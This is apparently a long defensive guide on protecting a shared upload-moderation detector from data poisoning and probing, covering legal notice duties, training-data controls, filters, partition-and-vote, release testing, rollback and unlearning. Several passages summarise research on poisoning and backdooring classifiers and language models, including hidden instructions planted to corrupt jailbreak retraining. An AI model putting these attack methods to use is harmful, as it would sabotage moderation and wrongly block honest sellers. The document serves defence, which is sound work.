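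The duty applies whenever the service has the user's contact details, except for deceptive high-volume commercial content such as mass spam. The user must receive the statement no later than the day the restriction takes effect. The marketplace can take longer to decide, but it can't remove a photo and explain why a week later. It also can't secretly lower a suspected prober's listings in search results. Holding back a new photo for a day may count as a restriction, so the marketplace should keep such delays short and describe them in its terms.

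Article 17 doesn't mention scores or thresholds. It does require the explanation to be as precise as is reasonably possible and good enough for the user to challenge the decision, and a court might one day read more into that. For now, a notice like this one would probably meet the main requirements:

"We removed the second photo in your listing because it shows a switchblade, which section 4 of our rules prohibits. Our software detected it, and no employee reviewed the decision. The removal is permanent and applies in all countries. You can complain to us free of charge within six months, use a certified dispute-settlement body or go to court."

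The notice tells a prober that software made the decision, which the prober might otherwise have guessed from the delay. It doesn't reveal the score, the threshold, the model version or which part of the photo mattered most. If the account's age or a series of similar uploads contributed to the decision, the marketplace should mention that, but it doesn't have to give the weight of each signal. It also needs a published rule against submitting many variants of one photo if it wants to block people for doing so.

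In such notices, the marketplace can't explain what was wrong if its provider returns only "prohibited", so the provider should return a specific class, even to customers who don't receive exact scores. The marketplace can translate the class into one of its own rules before the seller sees it.

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain free of charge through the platform's internal system. People who reported content and disagree with the platform's response can also complain. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform can't rely on software alone. The platform must give reasons for its decision on a complaint and reverse the original decision if the complaint shows that it was wrong.

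Probers can also learn from complaints. The platform can't close this channel, but when people frequently submit obviously unfounded complaints, Article 23 requires it to warn them and then stop processing their complaints for a reasonable period. Articles 20 and 23 generally exempt companies with fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Article 17 has no such exemption, so even a small marketplace has to explain its blocks.

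## Controlling what enters the training data

Even if a platform hides scores and watches for probing, the detector's provider may still train on the platform's uploads. The provider chooses which uploads to use, and it can make poisoning harder through measures ranging from a contract clause to a different training method.

### Training without uploads

The simplest measure is not to train on a platform's content unless the platform asks for it, which is Microsoft's default for Content Safety. Sellers' uploads, reports and appeals then stay out of the training data, and the provider has to license photos or take its own. It can still use feedback to decide which photos to get, and an attacker could at most influence that choice. For example, if moderators on several platforms keep overruling the detector on kitchen knives, the provider can commission 2,000 photos of kitchen knives and train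 on those.

Commissioned photos lag behind real uploads because sellers keep changing how they present banned goods. A studio also can't stage every kind of prohibited content.

A provider that fills gaps in its training data with material from the web gives strangers another way to poison it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), which deals with text for language models, found that pages where anybody can post without logging in make up a significant share of the web that crawlers can reach. It suggests separating users' comments from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages with open submission forms, and comparing copies of a page from successive crawls, because user content that has appeared since the last crawl is riskier. A provider could treat scraped photos the same way and prefer those from a manufacturer's own catalogue to those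 from a public forum.

### Quarantine

If the provider does train on uploads, it can quarantine them first, perhaps for 60 days. In that time buyers complain about counterfeits, moderators decide appeals, and the marketplace closes accounts. Suppose a seller uploads 40 photos of fake watches, and the marketplace closes the account ten days later. The provider can then discard all 40 photos if the marketplace tells it which ones came from the closed account. Without the quarantine, some of the photos that passed may already be in the next training set, labeled "allowed".

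The delay also slows an attacker who uploads photos, waits for the next release and checks whether the photos had any effect. With monthly retraining, each test would take two to three months instead of at most one.

A waiting period before training delays legitimate material just as long, so the detector learns about new kinds of prohibited content later. Rapid Response, a scheme for quickly retraining a classifier on new jailbreaks, is meant to avoid such delays. Huang and colleagues argue that such a system can't combine fast adaptation, good generalisation and resistance to manipulated training data. As a compromise, a provider could have its own staff pick urgent examples and check them by hand, while everything else waits.

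Quarantining photos before training on them works only if something reveals the attack before the quarantine ends. If an attacker uploads a photo of a gun next to a rival's teapot and the detector correctly blocks it, nobody will complain, so the photo will look as sound after 60 days as it did on the first day. Holding photos longer also conflicts with deleting them early to protect uploaders' privacy.

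### Independent labels

A provider can have uploads relabelled by people who don't see the detector's score, the moderator's decision or the seller's appeal. Relabelling a million items a month costs too much, but the provider can limit it to the riskiest ones. Relabelling the 15,000 successful appeals from all 50 platforms would cost $500 to $600 a month at the rates for ordinary image labelling used earlier.

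The check on training labels has to be independent of the uploader as well as the detector. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes an attack on malware detectors through the antivirus software that labels their training data. The software is separate from the detectors, but the attacker can steer its verdicts on borderline files.

Even perfectly independent labels don't always stop poisoning. In *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019) analysed a simple classifier that learns from one item at a time and changes slightly with each. The attacker wants to turn it into a particular faulty version and can choose any item to submit, but somebody else labels the items.

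If any correctly labelled items push straight towards the faulty version, however weakly, the attack succeeds quickly, because halving the remaining distance takes roughly the same number of items each time. If the correct labels rule out every push in that direction, no number of items is enough. Between these extremes, the attack can be anything from easy to impossible. This is a mathematical result, which Wang and colleagues didn't test because they lacked suitable labelling functions for their datasets.

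If the detector has recorded counterfeit watches at the marketplace as "allowed", a competent labeller corrects the label, and the photos then help train the detector to catch counterfeits. Relabelling doesn't help with the photo of the gun next to the teapot, because the correct label is the one the attacker wants. A provider could ask labellers to mark the part of the photo that shows the gun and train only on that part, though this makes labelling slower and more expensive.

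### Caps per uploader and per platform

Bursztein recommends preventing a small group of users or IP addresses from supplying a large share of the training data. The provider can limit how many examples it takes from each user, or give each additional example from the same user less weight.

Suppose the provider takes at most 20 items per account each month. An attacker then needs 10,000 ÷ 20 = 500 accounts to supply 1% of the million training items. The attacker needs only eight accounts to supply 150 items, or 0.015%, the rate that was enough to get TikTok flagged as malware. The table adds two stricter caps, again at $2 per account.

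| Items allowed per account | Accounts for 1% (10,000 items) | Accounts for 0.015% (150 items) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 ($1,000) | 8 ($16) |
| 5 | 2,000 ($4,000) | 30 ($60) |
| 1 | 10,000 ($20,000) | 150 ($300) |

Caps hinder an attack on the whole detector far more than an attack on one rival. The eight accounts used against a rival are easy to buy and hard to notice, but 500 new accounts that all post similar photos may attract attention.

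Applying these rates to the marketplace's detector is an assumption, because the 1% comes from a spam filter and the 0.015% from Android malware detectors. Five copies were enough in the TikTok experiment. If five were also enough in a much larger training set, one account could supply them all under a cap of 20.

The provider may still get enough training data if it caps each account at one item. If sellers post 30 photos a month on average, the 150 million monthly photos come from 5 million accounts, five times as many as the provider needs for a million items.

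A cap of 20 would make no difference for many uploads. If the provider draws items at random, an account has to upload about 3,000 photos to get 20 into the training data. An account that the marketplace closes after three flags can't supply more than three flagged photos. The cap matters more when the provider deliberately collects photos of one product, or when a customer sends it corrections directly.

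It also matters for user reports, where the provider should count the reporter's contributions rather than the uploader's. In the earlier example, five accounts reported the same 200 listings and got them all recorded as prohibited. If the provider had counted only 20 reports per account, those accounts could have mislabeled only 20 listings.

Capping the number of training items taken from each platform limits how much poisoned data an attacker can add by becoming a customer. It also keeps poisoning from getting easier on the remaining platforms when others opt out. With a limit of 20,000 items per platform, an upload's chance of selection stays at one in 150 even if 49 of the 50 platforms opt out, though the provider then has to find the other 980,000 items elsewhere.

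New customers should start with a lower limit, but even 1,000 items would be more than enough for a targeted attack. A limit within each category is more useful against such attacks. If the training data contains 300 photos of one type of watch and no account may supply more than 1% of any category, each account can add only three.

### Near-duplicates

An attacker who wants the detector to misclassify one product will often submit many similar photos of it. The provider can fingerprint the candidate items, much as it does for query monitoring, and keep only one from each group of near-copies. This might have reduced the suspicious ransomware variants on VirusTotal to a single training example.

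The altered copies of TikTok also lay close together in the training data, according to Lan and colleagues. Removing near-duplicates would probably have reduced five copies to one, though the researchers didn't test this. If near-copies have different labels, a person should look at them, because the disagreement may come from an attack or an honest mistake.

Removing near-duplicates doesn't harm honest users, and the provider loses little useful training data, since a detector learns little from extra copies of a manufacturer's picture. The provider should remove them before it crops or mirrors photos to get more training examples, or it will also remove the copies it made itself. An attacker can avoid the check by uploading photos that differ enough from each other, but these take more work to produce.

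### Filters that look for harmful items

A filter is meant to detect poisoned items by their effect on the detector or by how they differ from other items. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues proposed a filter called Reject On Negative Impact alongside their attacks on the spam filter SpamBayes. It tests whether training on an email makes the spam filter worse.

To decide whether to add a candidate email to the training data, the researchers drew 20 training emails and 50 test emails at random. They trained the filter once with the candidate and once without it, and compared how many test emails each version classified correctly. They did this for five random draws and rejected the candidate if including it clearly lowered the average number classified correctly.

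The test caught every attack email that contained a whole dictionary's worth of words, and it wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam emails. On average, each attack email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate emails by at least 6.8, compared with at most 4.4 for an ordinary spam email. The test failed against the contractor who sends spam mentioning rivals' names, because that attack harms one future email and the damage may not show on the emails the provider already has. The same test on a photo detector would miss this kind of attack unless the test photos happened to include the rival's teapots.

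The test also takes a lot of computation, because every candidate requires at least five extra rounds of training. This is practical for SpamBayes, which only has to update its word counts. A million photos would require at least 5 million rounds, which would take one machine 58 days at one second per round. The provider could instead test everything from one account or platform together, but rejecting a batch would also discard any legitimate items in it.

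Nelson and colleagues' other defence keeps all the emails and recalculates the filter's thresholds after each retraining. It relies on an attack raising the scores of spam and legitimate mail alike, so that spam still scores higher. An attack on one sender's emails can change that order.

#### Filters that look for unusual items

Filters that need less computation remove items that look unusual for their class. Wang and colleagues also compared three of these in their 2019 study, using simple classifiers and a stream of training data in which one item in ten was poisoned. The weakest filter rejected only items with extreme values. A stricter one rejected items too far from the average of their class, and it worked better on three of the four datasets. The best one, called Slab, measured this distance only along the line between the averages of the two classes, the direction that matters most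 for telling them apart.

The filters also rejected honest items, so a very strict setting harmed the classifiers. They mostly made the fewest mistakes when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the honest items. At those settings, the hypothetical provider would lose 100,000 to 300,000 honest photos a month, including many of the unusual ones it most needs.

The filters worked less well when the classification was harder. The attacker had little success on a small medical dataset, where the classifier learned a lot from each unpoisoned item. On film reviews, which are harder to classify, weak filters let the attacker cause more errors than there were poisoned items. Moderation is presumably closer to the film reviews in difficulty. Wang and colleagues calculated the averages from clean data that the attacker couldn't alter, so a provider would need a trusted set of photos to start from. They also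 studied attacks on the classifier as a whole, not on its decisions about one seller's goods.

Lan and colleagues tested a filter against a targeted attack, in which they added 100 altered copies of TikTok, labelled as malware, to the training data. The filter looks for mislabelled items by comparing each one with its nearest neighbours in the data. The table shows the results with 11 neighbours and detector thresholds that allowed one false positive in 1,000.

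| Detector | Runs that flagged TikTok, without filter | With filter | Malware caught, without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear model | 0% | 0% | 61.7% | 64.1% |
| Drebin, boosted decision trees | 80% | 0% | 86.8% | 69.3% |
| Drebin, neural network | 30% | 80% | 54.1% | 57.9% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 100% | 0% | 55.5% | 9.2% |
| MalScan, random forest | 100% | 0% | 62.6% | 12.7% |

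The filter protected TikTok with three detectors, but two of them then missed about nine in ten pieces of malware. They did almost as badly when the researchers filtered data without any poison, so a provider would miss this much malware every month, even without an attack. When the threshold allowed one false positive in 100, the filter hardly helped, and all five detectors still flagged TikTok in at least 90% of runs.

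The copies protected each other from the filter because the nearest neighbours of a copy were mostly other copies with the same wrong label. But the attacker had 100 copies, and the smallest successful attack used only five. With five, a copy would have four others among its 11 neighbours, and the remaining seven might well outvote them. Lan and colleagues didn't report testing the filter against so few copies. That would be worth testing, because a provider that removes near-duplicates first might leave the attacker with too few copies to get past the filter.

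Other experiments from 2026 gave similar results. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* tested several defences, including removing the 5% most suspicious items from each class. The defences weakened the attack in some cases, but none did so consistently. Many filters rely on poisoned items looking abnormal, but these were valid Windows programs that closely resembled ordinary ones.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones in a set of maths exercises for training a language model, then tested three programs that look for unusual text. The best program missed most of the poisoned examples, with an F1 score of 0.378. The attack was meant to extract other contributors' data, not to weaken an upload detector, but the filtering problem is similar because each poisoned example looked like an ordinary exercise.

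Knowing about an attack doesn't necessarily help either. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports a poisoning attack that survived several ways of cleaning language models' training data. In one of these, a language model reviewed the examples after the researchers had told it the attack's target and method and shown it samples.

#### Screening for hidden instructions

Filters work better when the poison must contain something conspicuous, such as the hidden instructions in Huang and colleagues' attack on Rapid Response. The researchers had a smaller model screen each submission before it reached the language model that writes new training examples. The smaller model wrongly rejected 3.8% of clean submissions and missed 10.3% of poisoned ones. The miss rate varied by type of attack and reached 24.1% for the hardest type.

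At the average acceptance rate, an attacker who needs 18 poisoned submissions accepted would have to send about 175. This is a real obstacle if each rejection puts an account at risk, but a small one if accounts are free.

Rejecting a submission worked better than trying to clean it. When the screening model tried to remove the suspicious part from attacks it had correctly detected, it deleted the whole text in 35% of cases and left traces of the attack in 56%.

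Huang and colleagues also replaced the language model that writes the examples with one trained to ignore such instructions. In an attack on questions about professional law, this cut the share of harmless questions that the classifier flagged from 98% to 0%. They tested both defences only against fixed, handwritten attacks, and they expect an attacker who adapts to the defence to do considerably better. They also cite work in which attackers got past the same resistant model.

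For a provider of image detectors, the resistant model matters mainly if a language model helps label the photos, since photos can also contain written instructions. Neither defence would help with the gun and the teapot, which contain no instructions.

### Training by partition and vote

A provider can limit how much damage each poisoned item does without having to recognise it. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into many groups and trains a separate sub-model on each. A fixed rule assigns each item to one group based only on its content, so an attacker can't change which groups other people's items go into. All the sub-models vote on each new photo, and it gets the class with the most votes.

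A poisoned item reaches only one sub-model and can therefore change only one vote. A changed vote takes one from the winning class and may give one to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. Apart from a small correction for ties, this gives a guarantee for each photo:

poisoned items the answer can withstand = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) ÷ 2

Suppose 250 sub-models vote on a photo of a teapot, 180 for "allowed" and 70 for "prohibited". The gap is 110 votes, and half of that is 55, so fewer than 55 poisoned items can't change the answer, whatever they contain. With 55, the vote could end in a tie at 125 each.

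This is well short of the 150 items in the example with eight accounts. Even a unanimous vote of 250 sub-models would guarantee the answer against only about 125 poisoned items. The guarantee assumes the worst case, in which every poisoned item reaches a different sub-model and changes its vote. If the rule scattered 150 items at random, they would reach about 113 of the 250 sub-models, and the teapot would be safe only if fewer than half of those changed their votes. An attacker who relies on five near-copies can change at most five votes, so the teapot is safe.

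Providing this guarantee reduces accuracy because each sub-model learns from a small part of the data. In the table, the median guarantee is the largest number of poisoned items at which the method still guarantees a correct answer for half of the test images.

| Images | Sub-models | Accuracy without an attack | Median guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 items |
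| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 items |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 items |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 items |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 items |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 55.7% | 5 items |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |

Digits are so easy that a sub-model can learn something useful from 20 of them. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photos in ten classes, and ordinary networks trained on all 50,000 training photos are usually more than 90% accurate. With 250 sub-models, each had only 200 photos and was 35% accurate on its own. Adding sub-models made the guarantee smaller in this case, because weak sub-models rarely agree by a wide margin. The hypothetical provider could give each of 250 sub-models 4,000 items, but a detector that misclassified even one photo in ten would be useless to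 a marketplace.

A variant defends against attacks that change only labels. Every sub-model trains on all the photos but uses only its own group's labels. On CIFAR-10 with 250 sub-models, accuracy was 90.3%, and the median guarantee rose to 124 wrong labels. The variant could help against false reports, which attach wrong labels to other people's photos, but it gives no guarantee if the attacker also uploads the photos.

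*Weaponizing Ground Truth* listed partition and vote among the defences that gave limited protection, but it tested the method with only five sub-models. Even if all five agree, the guarantee covers at most two poisoned items, so the result doesn't contradict Levine and Feizi's proof.

#### Larger datasets

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 1.28 million small images, close to the provider's million, in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). They made each sub-model smaller as the number of sub-models grew. With 16 sub-models, training took 2.9 hours instead of 5.3 for a single model. Classifying 50,000 images took 119 seconds instead of 15, though larger batches reduced this to 78. Without larger batches, the provider's 5 million daily photos would take 3.3 hours on one graphics processor instead of 25 minutes. That is practical, but 16 sub-models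 can guarantee an answer against at most eight poisoned items.

To estimate how many sub-models a provider can use without losing much accuracy, Wang and Feizi divide the size of the training set by the number of items needed to learn the task. If a usable detector needed 20,000 items, a training set of a million would be enough for 50 sub-models, and the guarantee could cover at most 25 poisoned items.

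Better methods may not improve this much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poisoning any training method can withstand. If the conjecture is right, partition and vote already comes within a constant factor of that limit, as long as the sub-models learn from as few examples as possible. Progress would then have to come mainly from models that need less data. Many image models need less because they start from a network already trained on other images. But if all the sub-models start from the same network, the guarantee doesn't cover poison in that network's own training data.

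#### Grouping by account

A provider could also assign items to groups by account instead of by content. Levine and Feizi didn't test this, but their argument still applies, because a corrupted sub-model has one vote whether it was trained on one poisoned item or 20. The eight accounts with 150 poisoned items could then change at most eight of the 250 votes. To overturn a vote of 180 to 70, an attacker would need at least 55 accounts, which would cost $110 at $2 each or $1,100 at $20 each.

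Grouping by account requires the same stable account codes as the caps. If the codes change every month to protect privacy, and the provider trains on a year of uploads, an attacker who uploads from one account all year could influence up to 12 votes. Grouping by platform would limit a dishonest customer to one vote, but each sub-model would learn from only one platform's photos and might classify photos from other platforms poorly.

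## Testing a retrained detector and undoing damage

Caps, filters and independent labels all let some poisoned items through, and a targeted attack may need only a handful. A provider should therefore test every retrained detector for poisoning and be able to roll back a bad release.

### From golden set to full release

A cautious provider releases a new version in stages, and a platform can repeat most of them for itself.

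| Stage | What happens | What it can catch | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden set | The new version classifies carefully labelled test photos | Large losses of accuracy, and errors on products in the set | Provider and platform |
| Side-by-side run | Both versions classify the same live photos, but only the old one's answers count | Changes on content that nobody thought to test | Provider, and any platform with access to both versions |
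| Limited release | The new version decides on a small share of uploads | Complaints, delays, and thresholds that no longer fit | Provider and platform |
| Full release | The new version decides on everything | Rare errors and late complaints | Provider and platform |

In a side-by-side run, which Bursztein calls a dark launch, the new version's mistakes affect nobody. But the marketplace has to pay to classify each photo twice, which would add $840 for a week's photos at Clarifai's price of $1.20 per thousand. Bursztein also suggests backtesting, or running the new version on past traffic. The marketplace already knows how appeals about those photos ended, so it can check many of the answers right away.

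A limited release shows how sellers and buyers react, but it covers little content. If the new version decides on 5% of the marketplace's photos, an error that affects one photo in 10,000 will come up about once every two days.

### Building a golden set

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site checks its moderators and the language models it uses for moderation. It compares their decisions with a "golden set" of content labeled by specialists in Pinterest's rules. Each published version of the set stays unchanged, so results from different months are comparable. The set deliberately contains a higher proportion of rare content and borderline cases than Pinterest's ordinary traffic. To extend the set, Pinterest uses a model to estimate how similar each candidate is to the items already in it, and the specialists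 label the least similar candidates first. Some candidates come from user reports, so an attacker might get a photo considered for the set but couldn't choose its label.

Even specialists disagree, so in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which is about judging AI models' answers, a senior expert settles disputed items. Harder cases go to a larger group, which votes if it can't agree. The pattern of disagreements also helps improve the instructions. A platform without specialists can use several ordinary reviewers instead. On Pinterest's test set for adult content, the majority verdict of three non-experts was 3.6 percentage points more accurate than one non-expert's.

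Pinterest regularly runs the same language model, with the same instructions, on the same version of the golden set. If the results change, the cause is probably a technical fault or a change in outside software. A marketplace can use this check to notice unannounced changes to its provider's detector.

Almost any platform can label a small test set. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 AI-generated images as safe or unsafe and discussed the ones they disagreed on. Three safety classifiers matched their labels on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the images. The best figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so 400 images were enough to choose between these classifiers but too few to measure a slight decline reliably.

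A platform that tests a provider's detector has to send its golden set of photos to that provider. Under terms like AWS's default ones, the provider could store the photos and train on them, and the detector might then do better on the test than on new photos. The platform should opt out of training before it runs the test, and replace some of the photos from time to time.

### Why average accuracy misses targeted poisoning

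Suppose a poisoned detector flags every photo of a rival's teapots, and these make up 0.01% of the marketplace's uploads, or ten photos a day. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points. On a random test set of 10,000 photos, the measured accuracy of a detector that is right 98% of the time typically varies by 0.14 points through luck alone, so the attack would be invisible. The set might not even contain one of the teapots. The chance that it contains at least one is

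1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%

A single teapot is also too small a sample to estimate the error rate reliably. The detector may get that one wrong through an ordinary mistake, or get it right and still misclassify half of the others.

Collecting test photos of the product itself is much more efficient. If the detector misclassifies a share r of such photos, the chance of seeing at least one error among n of them is 1 − (1 − r)^n. The table shows how many product photos give a 95% chance of catching an error, and how large a random test set would have to be to contain that many product photos on average.

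| Share of teapot photos misclassified | Teapot photos needed | Random test set needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 50,000 |
| 10% | 29 | 290,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,990,000 |

The provider doesn't know which product an attacker will choose, so it has to test many groups of content separately. It makes sense to group the content by type, language and file format. The damage may be largely confined to one format, as in the jailbreak experiments described earlier.

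Errors can be this narrow without any attack. In April 2025, a machine-learning model in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for businesses, sent legitimate mail to spam for two days. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*, the mistake particularly affected emails with links to Adobe.

Testing every combination gets expensive. Forty content types, five languages and three formats make 600 combinations, and testing each with 300 photos would take 180,000 photos. Labelling them would cost about $6,000 to $7,200 at the ordinary rates used earlier. If each test had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the provider would have to investigate about six false alarms per release. Testing content types, languages and formats separately requires only 48 groups and at most 14,400 photos, though it can miss an attack on one combination.

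### Where the old and new versions disagree

No golden set can cover 5 million sellers, but a side-by-side run can compare the two versions on every seller's photos. Researchers call an item that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong a *negative flip*. The negative flip rate is

negative flip rate = items right before and wrong now ÷ all test items

If a new detector corrects 70 of the old one's mistakes on 10,000 photos and makes 50 new ones, its accuracy rises by 0.2 points and its negative flip rate is 0.5%. Testers who look only at these figures may be reassured by the rise and miss that most of the 50 photos show the same teapots.

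It is normal for a retrained detector to disagree with its predecessor on some uploads. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, compared two copies of a network trained on the same images from different random starting points. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they gave different answers on 10.4% of the test images. That test had 1,000 classes, and a detector with only a few should disagree with its predecessor less often. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that adding new data can also cause many errors on inputs the old model classified correctly, even when average performance improves.

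If the old and new detectors disagree on 0.5% of the marketplace's photos, they disagree on 500 a day. If these include the ten teapots, the teapots make up 2% of the disagreements, compared with 0.01% of all photos. A reviewer who checks 300 of the disagreements at random will see about six teapots. The marketplace can make the pattern clearer by using its account records to sort the disagreements by seller.

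The provider can shorten the list by training the new version to keep the old one's correct answers. Yan and colleagues reduced the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% this way, while the error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. If the old version is already poisoned, however, the method can preserve its mistakes, because it treats an old answer as correct when it matches the label. If a counterfeit watch was labeled "allowed" and the old detector classified it the same way, the method would train the new version to keep that answer.

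Comparing two successive versions also misses poisoning that was already in the older one. An attacker might raise a teapot's score from 5 to 30 to 55 to 85 over successive releases, and only the last release would change the marketplace's decision. The provider should therefore compare scores as well as decisions, and keep a version from several months ago for comparison.

A new version can also be easier to evade than the old one on photos that both classify correctly. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes this loss of robustness as a separate kind of regression. The provider should therefore repeat its evasion tests before each release.

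### Version pinning and rollback

With *version pinning*, a platform keeps using one version of the detector until it chooses to switch. The marketplace can then test a new version on its own golden set and adjust its thresholds before the new scores affect any seller. The provider has to offer pinning, because a platform can use the version number in a response to see that the detector has changed, but not to return to the earlier version.

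A pinned older version is worse at recognizing new kinds of prohibited content, and probers have more time to study it. Keeping each version available for two or three months after its successor appears would give most platforms enough time to test the new one without leaving them on an outdated detector for long.

*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version after a bad release. On 25 April 2025, a day after Microsoft had dealt with the Adobe problem, its email service began sending legitimate mail from Gmail accounts to junk folders. The model had misclassified the messages because they resembled spam. Microsoft reported on 1 May that it had restored the previous version, according to the website Digitpatrox. Nothing indicates that anyone had poisoned the model, but the case shows that even a large company can take six days to undo a faulty update, and its customers may have to wait.

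Bursztein recommends preparing for such failures by testing an incident plan that includes controls to delay or halt processing and a list of people to call. If the marketplace discovers the teapot problem on a Saturday, it can send teapot photos to a reviewer instead of blocking them, without changing the rest of its screening.

A rollback helps only if the earlier version is clean. If poisoned photos entered the training data in March and the provider notices them in June, it has to return to a version trained before March. The photos are also still in the provider's training data, so the next retraining would bring the problem back.

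### Finding and removing the poison

The provider needs to record where each training item came from so that it can find poisoned photos later. A useful record contains the platform, a code for the account, the upload date, the photo's fingerprint, who or what supplied the label, and every detector version trained on the item. If an investigator finds five mislabelled photos of watches, the provider can look for near-copies, other photos from the same accounts, and other labels that depended on the same reporter or moderator.

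At 500 bytes each, these records take up just 0.5 GB for a million items. Keeping them conflicts with deleting account codes early for privacy, but the provider only has to keep codes for the items it trains on, which is about one upload in 150 under random selection.

The provider can then delete the poisoned items and retrain. For the hypothetical provider this is fairly easy, since it retrains every month anyway.

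Retraining works only if the provider finds enough of the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out that the new model can learn the same behaviour again from any poisoned items left in the data. After retraining, the provider should test the affected product specifically, with photos that weren't in the training data.

If the detector consists of many sub-models, the provider has to retrain only those that used the poisoned items. *MUBox* (2025), a comparison of methods for removing data from trained models, includes a design of this kind called SISA. SISA's accuracy on small colour photos was about 84%, compared with 93% for an ordinary single model, so easier retraining comes with a substantial loss of accuracy. Grouping the training data by account would limit how many sub-models need retraining.

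### Removal without full retraining

*Machine unlearning* methods try to remove the effect of certain training items from a model without retraining it from scratch. Some continue training on clean data, and others reverse the changes that the unwanted items caused.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned items and up to 10% of the computing time of the original training. None removed every kind of poison as well as retraining did.

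The results were best for poisoning meant to reduce overall accuracy. With 1,250 poisoned images among 50,000, the model's accuracy was 69.6%. Continued training on the clean images raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a retrained model. Two other methods reduced accuracy to chance.

Continued training typically failed to undo targeted poisoning, even though the model's overall accuracy remained good. A provider that checked only overall accuracy would wrongly conclude that it had repaired the detector. Pawelczyk and colleagues, who tested their explanation on simpler models, suggest that poisoned items push a model further than ordinary items do, and in a direction that training on clean items hardly corrects.

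The MUBox results were also inconsistent. Most methods removed a simple backdoor without much loss of accuracy. After a label-swapping attack, several methods restored accuracy, but the model still gave the poisoned images the attacker's labels. One method failed this way with 2,500 poisoned images but was among the best with 5,000. These tests, too, assumed that the model's owner had identified the poison.

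In practice, the list of manipulated items is often incomplete. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that existing methods quickly get worse when the developer has identified less than 80% of them. Some newer methods try to work with less information. Schoepf and Foster's method, which starts from a partial list, reduced the average accuracy loss from unlearning to 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method.

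In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) use a small set of examples with similar corruption to estimate how the corruption changed the model, and then subtract that change. They report that this almost eliminated backdoors and recovered much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. Because the method doesn't need the original training data, it could help a provider that has already deleted the uploads, as long as the provider can guess what the poison looked like.

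The most encouraging recent result comes from text summarisers. In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) searched for training examples that had unusually strong influence on the model, checked them for suspicious content and reversed their effect. This restored an average of 85.3% of the model's original behaviour and used between a sixth and a quarter of the resources needed for full retraining. It still restored 78% to 82% against attackers who adapted to the method.

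But poisoned examples made up at least 2.5% of the data in these tests, compared with 0.015% in the TikTok experiment. Five photos of a teapot among a million might not stand out in the same way. For an upload detector, unlearning is at best a stopgap until the next full retraining, and the provider should test it on the affected product before relying on it.

Attackers can also exploit unlearning. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes users who contribute data chosen to make some unlearning methods much slower when they later ask for its deletion. A provider that handles deletions through its regular monthly retraining avoids this problem.

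### Reviewing past decisions

Replacing the faulty detector doesn't restore the listings it wrongly blocked or remove the prohibited ones it let through. After the Adobe incident, Microsoft said it had started a process called "Replay Time Travel" on the affected links, according to Digitpatrox. The name suggests that Microsoft checked the links again. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* (2026) reported that in February 2026, changed detection criteria led the same email service to quarantine legitimate messages as phishing. Engineers reviewed the quarantined messages and restored the legitimate ones, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft Investigates Exchange Online Issue Causing False Phishing Alerts*.

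The marketplace can do the same if it has kept the photos and recorded which version made each decision. Suppose the faulty version was in use for 20 days and screened 2 million photos. If it flagged 1% of them, running the repaired detector on those 20,000 photos would cost $24 at Clarifai's price. To look for prohibited photos that the faulty version missed, the marketplace would have to run the other 1.98 million as well, for another $2,376, although it could start with the affected categories.

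The platform should also reopen accounts it closed because of false flags and remove wrongly listed files from any shared list. The provider has to discard the labels the faulty detector produced during those 20 days, or the next version will learn the same mistakes.

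## Choosing between a shared, a private and a self-run detector

In the example so far, the provider trains one model on uploads from all 50 platforms. It could instead freeze the shared model and let each platform adjust its own settings, or train a private model for a single platform. A platform can also run the detector itself, using an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download.

| Arrangement | Who can poison it | How far damage spreads | Who can probe it | How fast it adapts to new abuse | What the platform pays |
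|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model that learns from all platforms | Uploaders, reporters and customers on any platform | All 50 platforms | Uploaders, and anyone who becomes a customer | With each monthly release, including from abuse on other platforms | A fee per photo |
| Shared frozen model with settings for each platform | Nobody through uploads, but possibly the sources of the original training data | All 50 for a flaw in the model, one for a bad setting | Uploaders, and anyone who becomes a customer | Minutes for a setting, months for a new version | A fee per photo and some staff time |
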